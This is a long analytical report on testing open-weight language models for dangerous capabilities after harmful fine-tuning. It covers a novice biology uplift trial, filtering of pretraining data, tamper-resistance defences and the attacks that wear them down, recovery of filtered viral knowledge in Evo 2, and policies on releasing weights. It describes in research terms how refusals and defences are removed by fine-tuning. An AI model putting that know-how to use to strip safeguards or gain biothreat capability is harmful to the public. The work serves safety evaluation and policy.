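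The 40% figure overstates the gain in skill because it compares many attempts with one. If every challenge had a 58% chance of success and attempts were independent, trying twice would raise the success rate to 82%. Real attempts are less independent, and Wei and colleagues found that revising the instructions worked better than plain repetition. So some of the gain is in skill, but the 40% figure doesn't show how much. The figure also comes from only 36 easy challenges, and its confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of challenges.

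These results can be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that expensive cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss. OpenAI compared its models on the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts, so its baseline already included most of what repeated attempts can add. In both studies, cheap changes to how a model was used could matter more than changing its weights.

Repetition helps less when an attacker can't start again after a failure. Wei and colleagues found the largest gains when the attacker could start again, and they recommend assessing the two situations separately.

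They also suggest that testers keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publish the evidence that it has stopped. A score that has levelled off is more informative than one that was still rising when the money ran out, although another method might raise it further. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows that success on the Cybench challenges rose steadily with the amount spent on each one. If a tester reports that a model solved, say, 30% of such challenges but doesn't report what the attempts cost, readers can't tell what an attacker with more money would achieve.

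### When scores rise but ability doesn't

So far, the danger has been that testers underestimate a model. Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it is.

One cause is contamination, where test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's 100 questions, and training exposes it to the answers to 20 typical ones. It now gets all 20 right, along with 48 of the other 80, and scores 68%, though its knowledge of biology or hacking has hardly changed. Capability training increases this risk because testers look for training material close to the skill they want to measure, and that material often resembles the test too.

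A model can also learn too narrowly without seeing any of the answers. It may pick up the usual form of the questions, the mistakes that question writers tend to plant, or the answer length that the grader prefers. Wei and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained their hacking model for longer on its own successes. It scored higher on the practice challenges with a single attempt, but its solutions became less varied. When given many attempts, it did worse than the version with less training on both the practice challenges and the final test.

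Testers can detect narrow learning by comparing a model's gains on tests that vary in how closely they resemble the training material. If the model gains 20 points on questions similar to its training material but only two on problems that other experts wrote independently, most of the 20-point improvement probably won't help an attacker.

Score inflation can't explain a low score, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below the experts at correcting laboratory procedures. But a developer needs to rule out inflation before withholding a model because of a high score. Otherwise, it might give up the benefits of release for no gain in safety.

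Even when fine-tuning produces a real improvement, the ability may have come from the original weights or from the training data. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate this with translation. A model that translates French words well when asked to act as a professional translator already had the skill, but if the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, the prompt supplied it. Fine-tuning on expert material can supply skill in the same way. The finished model is equally dangerous in either case, but the source of the skill affects how much of the danger should be attributed to the original weights. If most of the skill came from the training data, an attacker could probably have used the same data on another model.

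### From test scores to a laboratory bench

A model may have the knowledge its high score indicates and still be of little help to a person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters for dangerous requests and replies off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models.

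Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial, was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

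The other results were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People with models also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. This estimate deserves less weight than the main measure because the researchers had not planned the analysis before the study.

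The trial doesn't rule out uplift from the models. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% to finish without models and 40.4% to finish with them, but far fewer finished in both groups. At those lower rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The study does show that test scores are a poor guide to how much a model helps novices. Leading models had already beaten experts on written biology tests. Participants with access to several models, including o3, which OpenAI used as its comparison for gpt-oss, still did no better on the main measure than people with a search engine. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write the test questions and can spot a wrong answer or ask a better follow-up question, while novices often can't. For instance, the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences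 and materials in the assembly task. The second is that participants may have got less out of the models than they could have. About 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

More experienced users might have done better. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and nobody had fine-tuned the models or built special software for the tasks. For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", the phrase OpenAI used for gpt-oss. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt would be, because participants received a working laboratory and supplies, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

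A worst-case test of a model and a trial with ordinary people measure different things, so neither can replace the other. To find out what fine-tuning adds to real uplift, researchers would have to run a trial comparing a group using the original model with a group using the fine-tuned one. Hong and colleagues instead compared access to unmodified models with no access.

### Why estimates go out of date

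A released model's weights stay the same, but the ways of using them improve. Each new method gives attackers more modifications to try, so the worst case may rise after the test but cannot fall. A result from August 2025 describes what testers could get a model to do with the methods, data and tools available at the time.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Anyone who holds the weights can apply many of these techniques to an older model. According to *TamperBench* (2026), cheaper methods are also making it easier to tamper with open-weight models, so a small group may later be able to afford a modification that only a well-funded group could afford at release.

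Better teacher models have a similar effect, because the quality of their examples limits what fine-tuning can bring out. As stronger models appear, attackers can get better examples from them. Developers' filters can't fully prevent this. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that even a stronger model's harmless outputs can raise a weaker open model's harmful capability. OpenAI saw no benefit when it trained gpt-oss on hacking-challenge solutions generated by a forerunner of o3, but that result applies to one teacher model from 2025.

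Estimates of uplift also go out of date. Since the novice trial, developers have built biology-specific systems that, according to Hong and colleagues, make significantly fewer errors when analyzing genetic sequences and writing laboratory procedures. Novices are also getting more used to working with language models. Either change could increase how much a model of a given ability helps in the laboratory.

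An open-weight model can add less risk once stronger models are released, even if better fine-tuning methods make it more capable. An attacker who can download a stronger model such as Kimi K3 has less reason to spend money on improving gpt-oss. An old estimate may therefore understate what gpt-oss could do today and overstate how much its availability adds to the danger. Testers can correct both errors by repeating the evaluation with current methods and including the newest open-weight models in the comparison.

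## Can a model be built so that harmful fine-tuning gains little?

A developer may be able to limit the worst an attacker could do with its model, even if it can't measure it. It can leave hazardous material out of pretraining, so that an attacker would have to teach the model that material from scratch. It can also train the finished model so that later harmful training either fails or ruins the model. The only way to check either defence is to fine-tune the protected model as an attacker would.

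In tests on language models, filtering the training data has withstood far more fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, at least for specialised biology. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. In models trained on DNA, fine-tuning has restored part of what the developers left out.

### Filtering the pretraining data

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini could not isolate the effect of filtering, because the two models differed in other ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by training several language models from scratch, all with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the full dataset and others on filtered versions of it.

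The filter targeted text on subjects such as dual-use virology, as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A program first checked documents for terms on a list, and more than 90% passed. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest, which made up about 8% of the main pretraining text and 9% of the text in a smaller final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged to be ordinary science, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

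The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

They then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. (Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.) The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

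Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning, which matters because legitimate users often retrain open-weight models. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has. The unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

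Measuring what a model doesn't know proved difficult. On the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. One attack on the models' internal activity raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the second version, perhaps because it taught the models tricks for picking options. The Safety Gap Toolkit takes its knowledge questions from the same benchmark, so some of the accuracy it reports may also come from such tricks.

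#### When the information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model's lack of knowledge would still be a safeguard if the model could look things up. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the summaries, so the two defences complement each other. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the summaries, whichever defences it had.

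O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when one summary contains the whole answer, but less so when a novice needs help to understand a paper or combine information from several. Browsing also accounted for much of the biology improvement in OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, so an attacker would probably give a filtered model a browser too.

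The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly by making them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

#### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data is the more serious obstacle. The benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. That might stop an individual, but the attacker OpenAI imagined had a seven-figure budget for computing alone.

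The experiment's design also favoured filtering, because the researchers took the filter's keywords from documents collected for the same benchmark they used as the test. A developer has to guess which facts will matter to an attacker, so its filter may fit the real danger less well.

The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the standard benchmark. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the data that remains. These experiments don't show whether filtering becomes less effective as models improve.

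### Training the finished model to resist

A developer that has already trained its model can't filter the data without starting again. It can, however, train the model further to make an attack harder. *A Few Steps Further* describes the aims of such defences using a model's prediction loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a given answer:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each successive word)

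If the model gives every word of an answer a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 90% it is only 0.11. *A Few Steps Further* defines two versions:

- Harmful loss is the average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them.
- Capability loss is the average prediction loss on tasks that measure general ability.

An attacker wants both harmful loss and capability loss to be low. Anchoring defences are designed to keep harmful loss high however much the attacker trains the model. Self-destruction defences allow harmful loss to fall but are designed to make capability loss rise as it does.

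#### An early claim of success

One of the best-known anchoring methods is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it to restrict knowledge about weapons and to protect refusals. During training, the software simulates a short attack on a copy of the model, checks how the attacked copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will behave better. In general form, defences of this kind minimise

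ordinary safety and capability loss + λ × penalty on the model after a simulated attack

where λ sets how much weight the developer gives to the attacked copy. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that theirs was the first method to withstand the attacks in their own demanding evaluation, and that progress on tamper resistance was possible.

Qi, Wei and colleagues soon weakened that conclusion in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. According to *A Few Steps Further*, routine changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, overturned the original findings. The seed controls chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. Attackers can easily try different seeds, so a defence that works with one and fails with another offers almost no protection.

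TAR also reduced models' fluency and unrelated abilities in two earlier evaluations cited by O'Brien and colleagues. They left it out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to use.

#### Why the protection wears off

*A Few Steps Further* reviews fifteen defences and argues that they share the weakness of assuming a limited attacker. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights. Others scramble the internal patterns that harmful answers rely on at the time of release. Some prepare the model for a short simulated attack, and others train it so that becoming more harmful also makes it less capable. Once the weights are public, nothing maintains these protections, and an attacker who keeps training can move the model beyond the conditions the defence was designed for.

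The researchers tested this by applying six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model with three versions of the same attack, for 72 runs in all, and let training continue well past the early stages. Another model scored how useful the answers to harmful requests were, from 0 to 1. This harmfulness score rose between release and the end of training in all 72 runs, by 0.37 on average.

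All 72 runs showed a rise, but the smallest was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. By the end of the most aggressive version of the attack on Llama 3.1, the defences made practically no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

Other results under the same version of the attack were more mixed. Capability here is the share of correct answers on 600 general questions.

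| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely on Llama 2, since the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one released. With CTRAP, a self-destruction method, the attacker's model lost some capability but remained usable. VAA defeated the attack on Qwen3 by reducing the model's performance to roughly the level of guessing. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout, but the developer would have had to release a much less capable model than the undefended Zephyr, which had a capability of 0.664 at release.

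The study used one attack dataset and one random seed per run, and it tested none of the defences that scramble a model's internal patterns. It measured whether models would give harmful answers, which depends mostly on whether they refuse. The results therefore show that refusals are hard to protect, but the study did not test whether an attacker could teach a model specialised knowledge it had never learned.

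### Tests on models trained on DNA

Filtering matters even more for biological sequence models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models can't be trained to refuse requests, so developers have relied mainly on leaving data out of training. Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts and generates DNA, was trained without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Two teams have fine-tuned Evo 2 to test whether the effect of that exclusion lasts.

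Both used perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It is e raised to the power of the model's prediction loss. A model that guessed evenly among DNA's four letters would have a perplexity of 4, and one that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on viruses that infect only bacteria. On twelve human viruses that neither copy had seen, the original model's median perplexity was 3.83, barely better than guessing. The control scored 3.73 and the copy trained on human viruses scored 3.55. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant, so this test gives only weak evidence that the second had learned general patterns about human viruses. On the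 viruses it had trained on, that copy's perplexity fell much further, to 2.16, but this could be largely memorisation.

A second test, on a virus absent from all the training data, gave somewhat better evidence of recovery. It measured how well the models could predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. Given one mutation that helps and one that doesn't, the copy trained on human viruses would rank them correctly about 59% of the time. The original and the control did no better than chance (50%). An existing tool built for this purpose reached about 80%, so an attacker would gain more from that tool than from the modified Evo 2. Black and colleagues tested only prediction, so their results don't show whether the model had become better at designing viruses.

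*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader set of tests called BioRiskEval. When the fine-tuning data included close relatives of the test virus, recovery was easy, and the model soon predicted the missing species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. A filter that removes individual dangerous species but leaves their relatives would therefore achieve little. Recovery was much harder when the fine-tuning data came from more distantly related groups. In one such experiment perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless sequences, and in another it did not fall significantly.

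Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2's rankings of mutations matched laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. But the researchers got 0.159 without fine-tuning, by training a simple statistical model on Evo 2's internal activity, which showed that the original score had understated the information already in the model.

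Part of the 0.159 correlation came from the examples used to train the statistical model, because the same method scored about 0.10 with an ordinary language model in place of Evo 2. Correlations this small have limited practical value, and Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's abilities remain modest and not easy to exploit.

Both teams therefore partly recovered weak abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, concludes from the first study that filtering alone is not enough. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, adds that filtering is becoming easier to undo in biological models because AI coding agents reduce the skill required.

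The text models in *Deep Ignorance* may have held up better because they were tested on particular facts, which a model can't easily infer from other facts. Related viruses, by contrast, share much of their genetic sequence, so a model can learn a good deal about one from another.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. This would explain why their results differ from those of studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. A model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, but it can't state an obscure result in virology unless it has read about it or can work it out. A developer can remove the few documents that contain such results and still have a model that is good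 at nearly everything else.

Cybersecurity is different because attackers and ordinary programmers use mostly the same skills. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do, write test programs and work out why they fail. A model learns these skills from ordinary software. Removing texts about hacking would leave most of them in place, and removing enough code to weaken them would make the model much less useful to programmers, who are among its main users. Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking tasks came from general weaknesses, which developers want to fix for everyone.

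*Deep Ignorance* covers only biology, so this argument rests on how the skills overlap, not on an experiment. The same overlap also limits filtering in biology. Finding the mistake in a common laboratory procedure requires knowledge that any working biologist has. A filter aimed at dangerous pathogens would probably leave that ability mostly intact, even though the ability could help a novice with a harmful project.

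### What a fair test of a defence would report

A defence delays an attacker, so a test should measure how long the delay is and what it costs the developer. A useful report would include:

- harmfulness and general capability at many points during the attack, with an undefended model under the same attack for comparison;
- whether harmfulness was still rising when the test ended;
- the model's general capability at release, compared with the undefended version;
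- results for several random seeds, datasets and types of attack, including attacks designed to defeat that defence, with the worst result given as prominently as the average;
- separate scores for willingness to answer and for knowledge, since a defence may protect one and not the other;
- results with and without reference material in the prompt, and for fine-tuning combined with such material;
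- the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data, which shows both whether ordinary users would break the defence by accident and how much of an attack's success comes from the harmful data.

The delay is easiest to interpret as an added cost. Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 2 for less than $200. A defence that multiplied that cost by ten would still leave it under $2,000, which might deter a curious individual but not an organised group. If attackers instead needed specialist data costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, a tenfold increase would exclude many more of them.

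Even a defence that passes such a test might fail against an attack that nobody tried. *A Few Steps Further* leaves open whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for longer.

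## How should the results decide whether weights are released?

No defence tested so far reliably stops harmful fine-tuning, so a developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to judge the model by what a fine-tuned copy can do. Whether that copy is too dangerous depends on what the developer compares it with.

A developer can judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing models and tools, or by its absolute risk, which is measured against a fixed threshold. Under the absolute standard, the developer withholds the weights of a model that crosses the threshold, even if a similar model is already public.

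OpenAI judged gpt-oss acceptable by both standards, so it didn't have to choose between them. The choice gets harder as open-weight models approach the threshold.

### The case for marginal risk

Withholding a model prevents only the harm it would have added. Suppose, with invented figures, that a malicious novice has a 2% chance of completing an attack with existing tools and a 2.1% chance with the new model as well. Withholding the model prevents the increase of 0.1 percentage points, but the 2% chance remains. It also keeps the model from researchers, companies and security teams that would have put it to good use.

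Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst specifies a threat, then works out how serious it would be without open-weight models and how well existing defences handle it. Next, the analyst examines the evidence of added risk and how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

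The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also used marginal risk in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Because that advice was about government restrictions on everyone, a developer deciding whether to release one model can reasonably be more cautious.

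### How small steps add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that harm depends on the total capability available to attackers, however many developers contributed to it. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some test and a score of 70 would be dangerous. A developer releases a model that scores 62, which adds only two points. If each later release also adds two points, then

number of releases to reach the threshold = (70 − 60) / 2 = 5

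Each of the five developers can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the fifth model is dangerous. The baseline never comes down, because nobody can recall published weights.

Measurement error makes the steps even easier to miss. With a margin of error as wide as the 13 points on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, a tester might describe even the full ten-point rise as noise.

Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to consider absolute risk too, since open-weight models could reach a high or critical level "even without any clear step change improvements". They expect even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. But they gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights.

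Developers could detect the drift by comparing every release with a baseline fixed at a certain date. The five releases would then score two, four, six, eight and ten points above the model that scored 60. The later developers could no longer call their contribution small, although each would have added no more than the first developer did.

### Does holding back one model help?

A developer can reply that withholding its model changes little if rivals release theirs anyway. Thinking Machines used a version of this argument for Inkling, noting that models at least as strong in the dangerous domains were already available to download and that defenders were already dealing with them.

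The reply is convincing for a model that only matches what is public, but much weaker for one that goes beyond it, as every release in the example does. Each developer would be justifying its own release by predicting someone else's, and if they all reason this way, their own releases will make the prediction come true.

Withholding the weights can also give defenders time to prepare before a comparable model appears. In cybersecurity, three months may be enough to find and repair many of the flaws that the model could exploit. A delay of that length helps less in biology, where some defences, such as new vaccines, can take years to develop.

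Once a comparably dangerous model is public, the marginal argument becomes much stronger, because keeping the next one closed no longer keeps the capability from anyone. A sensible policy might use the absolute standard for the first model to cross a threshold and the marginal standard for later models that are no more dangerous. Developers would still have an incentive to let someone else release such a model first, and the policy would work only if they compared the models fairly.

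### What an unequal comparison does to the estimate

Testers often fine-tune the new model and leave its rivals unmodified. The effect on the estimate depends on how much capability the tests missed in each model:

error in marginal risk = capability missed in the rival − capability missed in the new model

A positive error means the testers overestimated the marginal risk. For example, suppose fine-tuning brings out everything each model can do, raising the new model's score from 50 to 60 and its rival's from 52 to 61.

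| Models fine-tuned | New model | Rival | Apparent marginal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model | 60 | 52 | +8 |
| Neither | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Both | 60 | 61 | −1 |

Testing only the new model at full strength makes it look eight points more dangerous than its rival, when it is actually one point less dangerous. Because this kind of unequal comparison overstates the new model's marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues could still call the marginal risk of gpt-oss small after making one.

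The error goes the other way if the testers fine-tuned their model poorly and the rival was already close to its best, as it could be if its developer had trained it specifically for cybersecurity. Comparing the two models unmodified, as Meta did with Code World Model, can mislead in either direction.

The unequal comparison causes a less obvious problem under the absolute standard. If the danger threshold in the example is 65, the rival is only four points away from it, but seems to be 13 points away when tested unmodified. Testers would then underestimate how dangerous the public models have already become, as well as overestimate what the new model adds. If they lack the resources to fine-tune every rival, they could fine-tune just the strongest one.

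### A baseline that moves within months

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. With so short a gap, a finding about marginal risk can go out of date while a developer is still preparing the release. Meta, for example, took 66 days to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after promising to do so.

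Such a delay usually makes a release look safer by the marginal standard, because the public alternatives improve while the model stays the same. A developer that waits long enough can pass a marginal-risk test with almost any model. Under the absolute standard, waiting helps only if defences improve in the meantime.

The lag also gives defenders a rough warning period. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If the British estimate applied to that ability, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. This extrapolation is uncertain because the estimate was based on other models, and open-weight models could take longer to match an unusually large advance by a closed model.

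### Thinking Machines' criterion

Thinking Machines considers more than the marginal standard. It calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient" for release. It also asks whether the model makes existing capabilities easier to use, for instance because people can customise it or because it handles images and sound.

It also considers whether society is ready, meaning whether organisations can repair their systems early and detect attacks in progress. Its general rule is to choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports at each step, so a model too risky to publish today might become acceptable once defences have improved.

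The criterion is broader than a comparison of scores but much harder to check. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence would justify wider access, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should make it pause, or how to measure society's readiness. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until then, outsiders can't identify a result that would have stopped it from releasing Inkling's weights.

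### Meta's decisions on Muse

Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, assessed the model as likely to be "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower", low enough to release the model in its own products.

The safeguards were refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. Someone with the weights could remove the refusals and run the model where Meta couldn't monitor it. Even the refusal scores came from tests of the deployed product, which can include protections outside the model. The "moderate or lower" rating therefore supports a closed release but not an open one.

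Meta's results also show how the two standards can lead to different decisions. Three of its tests covered bottlenecks, difficult steps that could hold an attacker back. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
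| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A scored higher than Muse Spark on the biological test and the same on operational execution. A developer who considered only marginal risk could argue from these results that releasing Muse Spark's weights would add little risk in biology, though the argument would be weaker for chemistry. Under Meta's threshold, Muse Spark was too risky to release without safeguards. If that judgement was right, publicly available models already posed some of the same danger.

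#### From a closed model to an open one

On August 10, Meta released the weights of the much smaller Muse Glimmer. According to The Indian Express (2026), a compressed version needs less than 20 gigabytes of memory and runs on an ordinary computer with one consumer graphics processor. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of a larger model and evaluated it against the company's standards for open-weight releases. The same day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "soon".

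Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released version 1.3 in early September, it still planned to open version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish 1.3's weights.

Meta released the model's weights on October 15, as promised, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The release came with software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the same two methods that testers use to imitate attackers. This support helps legitimate developers, but it also makes the model easier to modify, which is one of the effects Thinking Machines thinks a developer should consider.

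Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received additional safety training because its weights would be public. Meta says the model met the thresholds for release, refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". When a developer publishes the full report after the weights, outsiders cannot challenge it before the release becomes irreversible.

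Meta doesn't explain in the announcement why the successor to a model rated "high risk" without safeguards qualified for open release. Version 1.2 may have been less capable in chemistry and biology, or Meta may have changed its assessment as other open models improved. Meta may also have counted the extra safety training as protection, which would be a weak basis for publishing weights. It also doesn't say in the announcement whether it tested the model with its refusals removed, although it had planned to add malicious fine-tuning to future evaluations.

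Meta still keeps its best models closed. Shortly before the October release, it introduced a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, without publishing the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, the company's AI chief, gave security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology. Opening an older model gives Meta more time to learn how people misuse it before releasing the weights. But an older model can still exceed a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities, even if it is only the company's second-best.

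### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Its biology threshold counts only help that novices would not otherwise have had, so even an absolute threshold includes a comparison. If models are compared with whatever is public today, the threshold rises with every release. The April 2025 version of the framework avoids this in biology by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

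That version also contains an exception based on marginal risk. If a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Meta has moved away from a purely marginal test. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a model could hardly do if another public model offered the same help. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases them on whether the model would "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which it could do even if similar models existed. The earlier version also committed Meta to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. In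 the same place, the later version refers to a table of measures instead.

According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same standards apply to open, API and closed models, and the company evaluates models before and after applying safeguards. For an open release, the results before safeguards are more informative. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published a test score above which it would have to keep weights private, and METR has criticised OpenAI for this.

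Companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

### What the law requires of testers

The European Union has binding rules on testing. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. (Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.)

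Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Constantin explains that genuinely open-source models are exempt from part of Article 53, which covers documentation, unless they carry systemic risk. According to TechCentral.ie, violations can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 55 doesn't mention fine-tuning, but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does. Its appendix on model evaluations requires signatories to minimise the risk of missing capabilities and lists fine-tuning among the suitable techniques. It also requires them to elicit capabilities as well as the malicious actors relevant to each risk could. For an open-weight model, those actors can include people who alter the weights, so a signatory that tested only with prompts would struggle to defend its results. However, the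 code lets signatories decide how much risk is acceptable.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to any model with systemic risk that Meta places on the European market, so Meta has to show in some other way that its testing is adequate.

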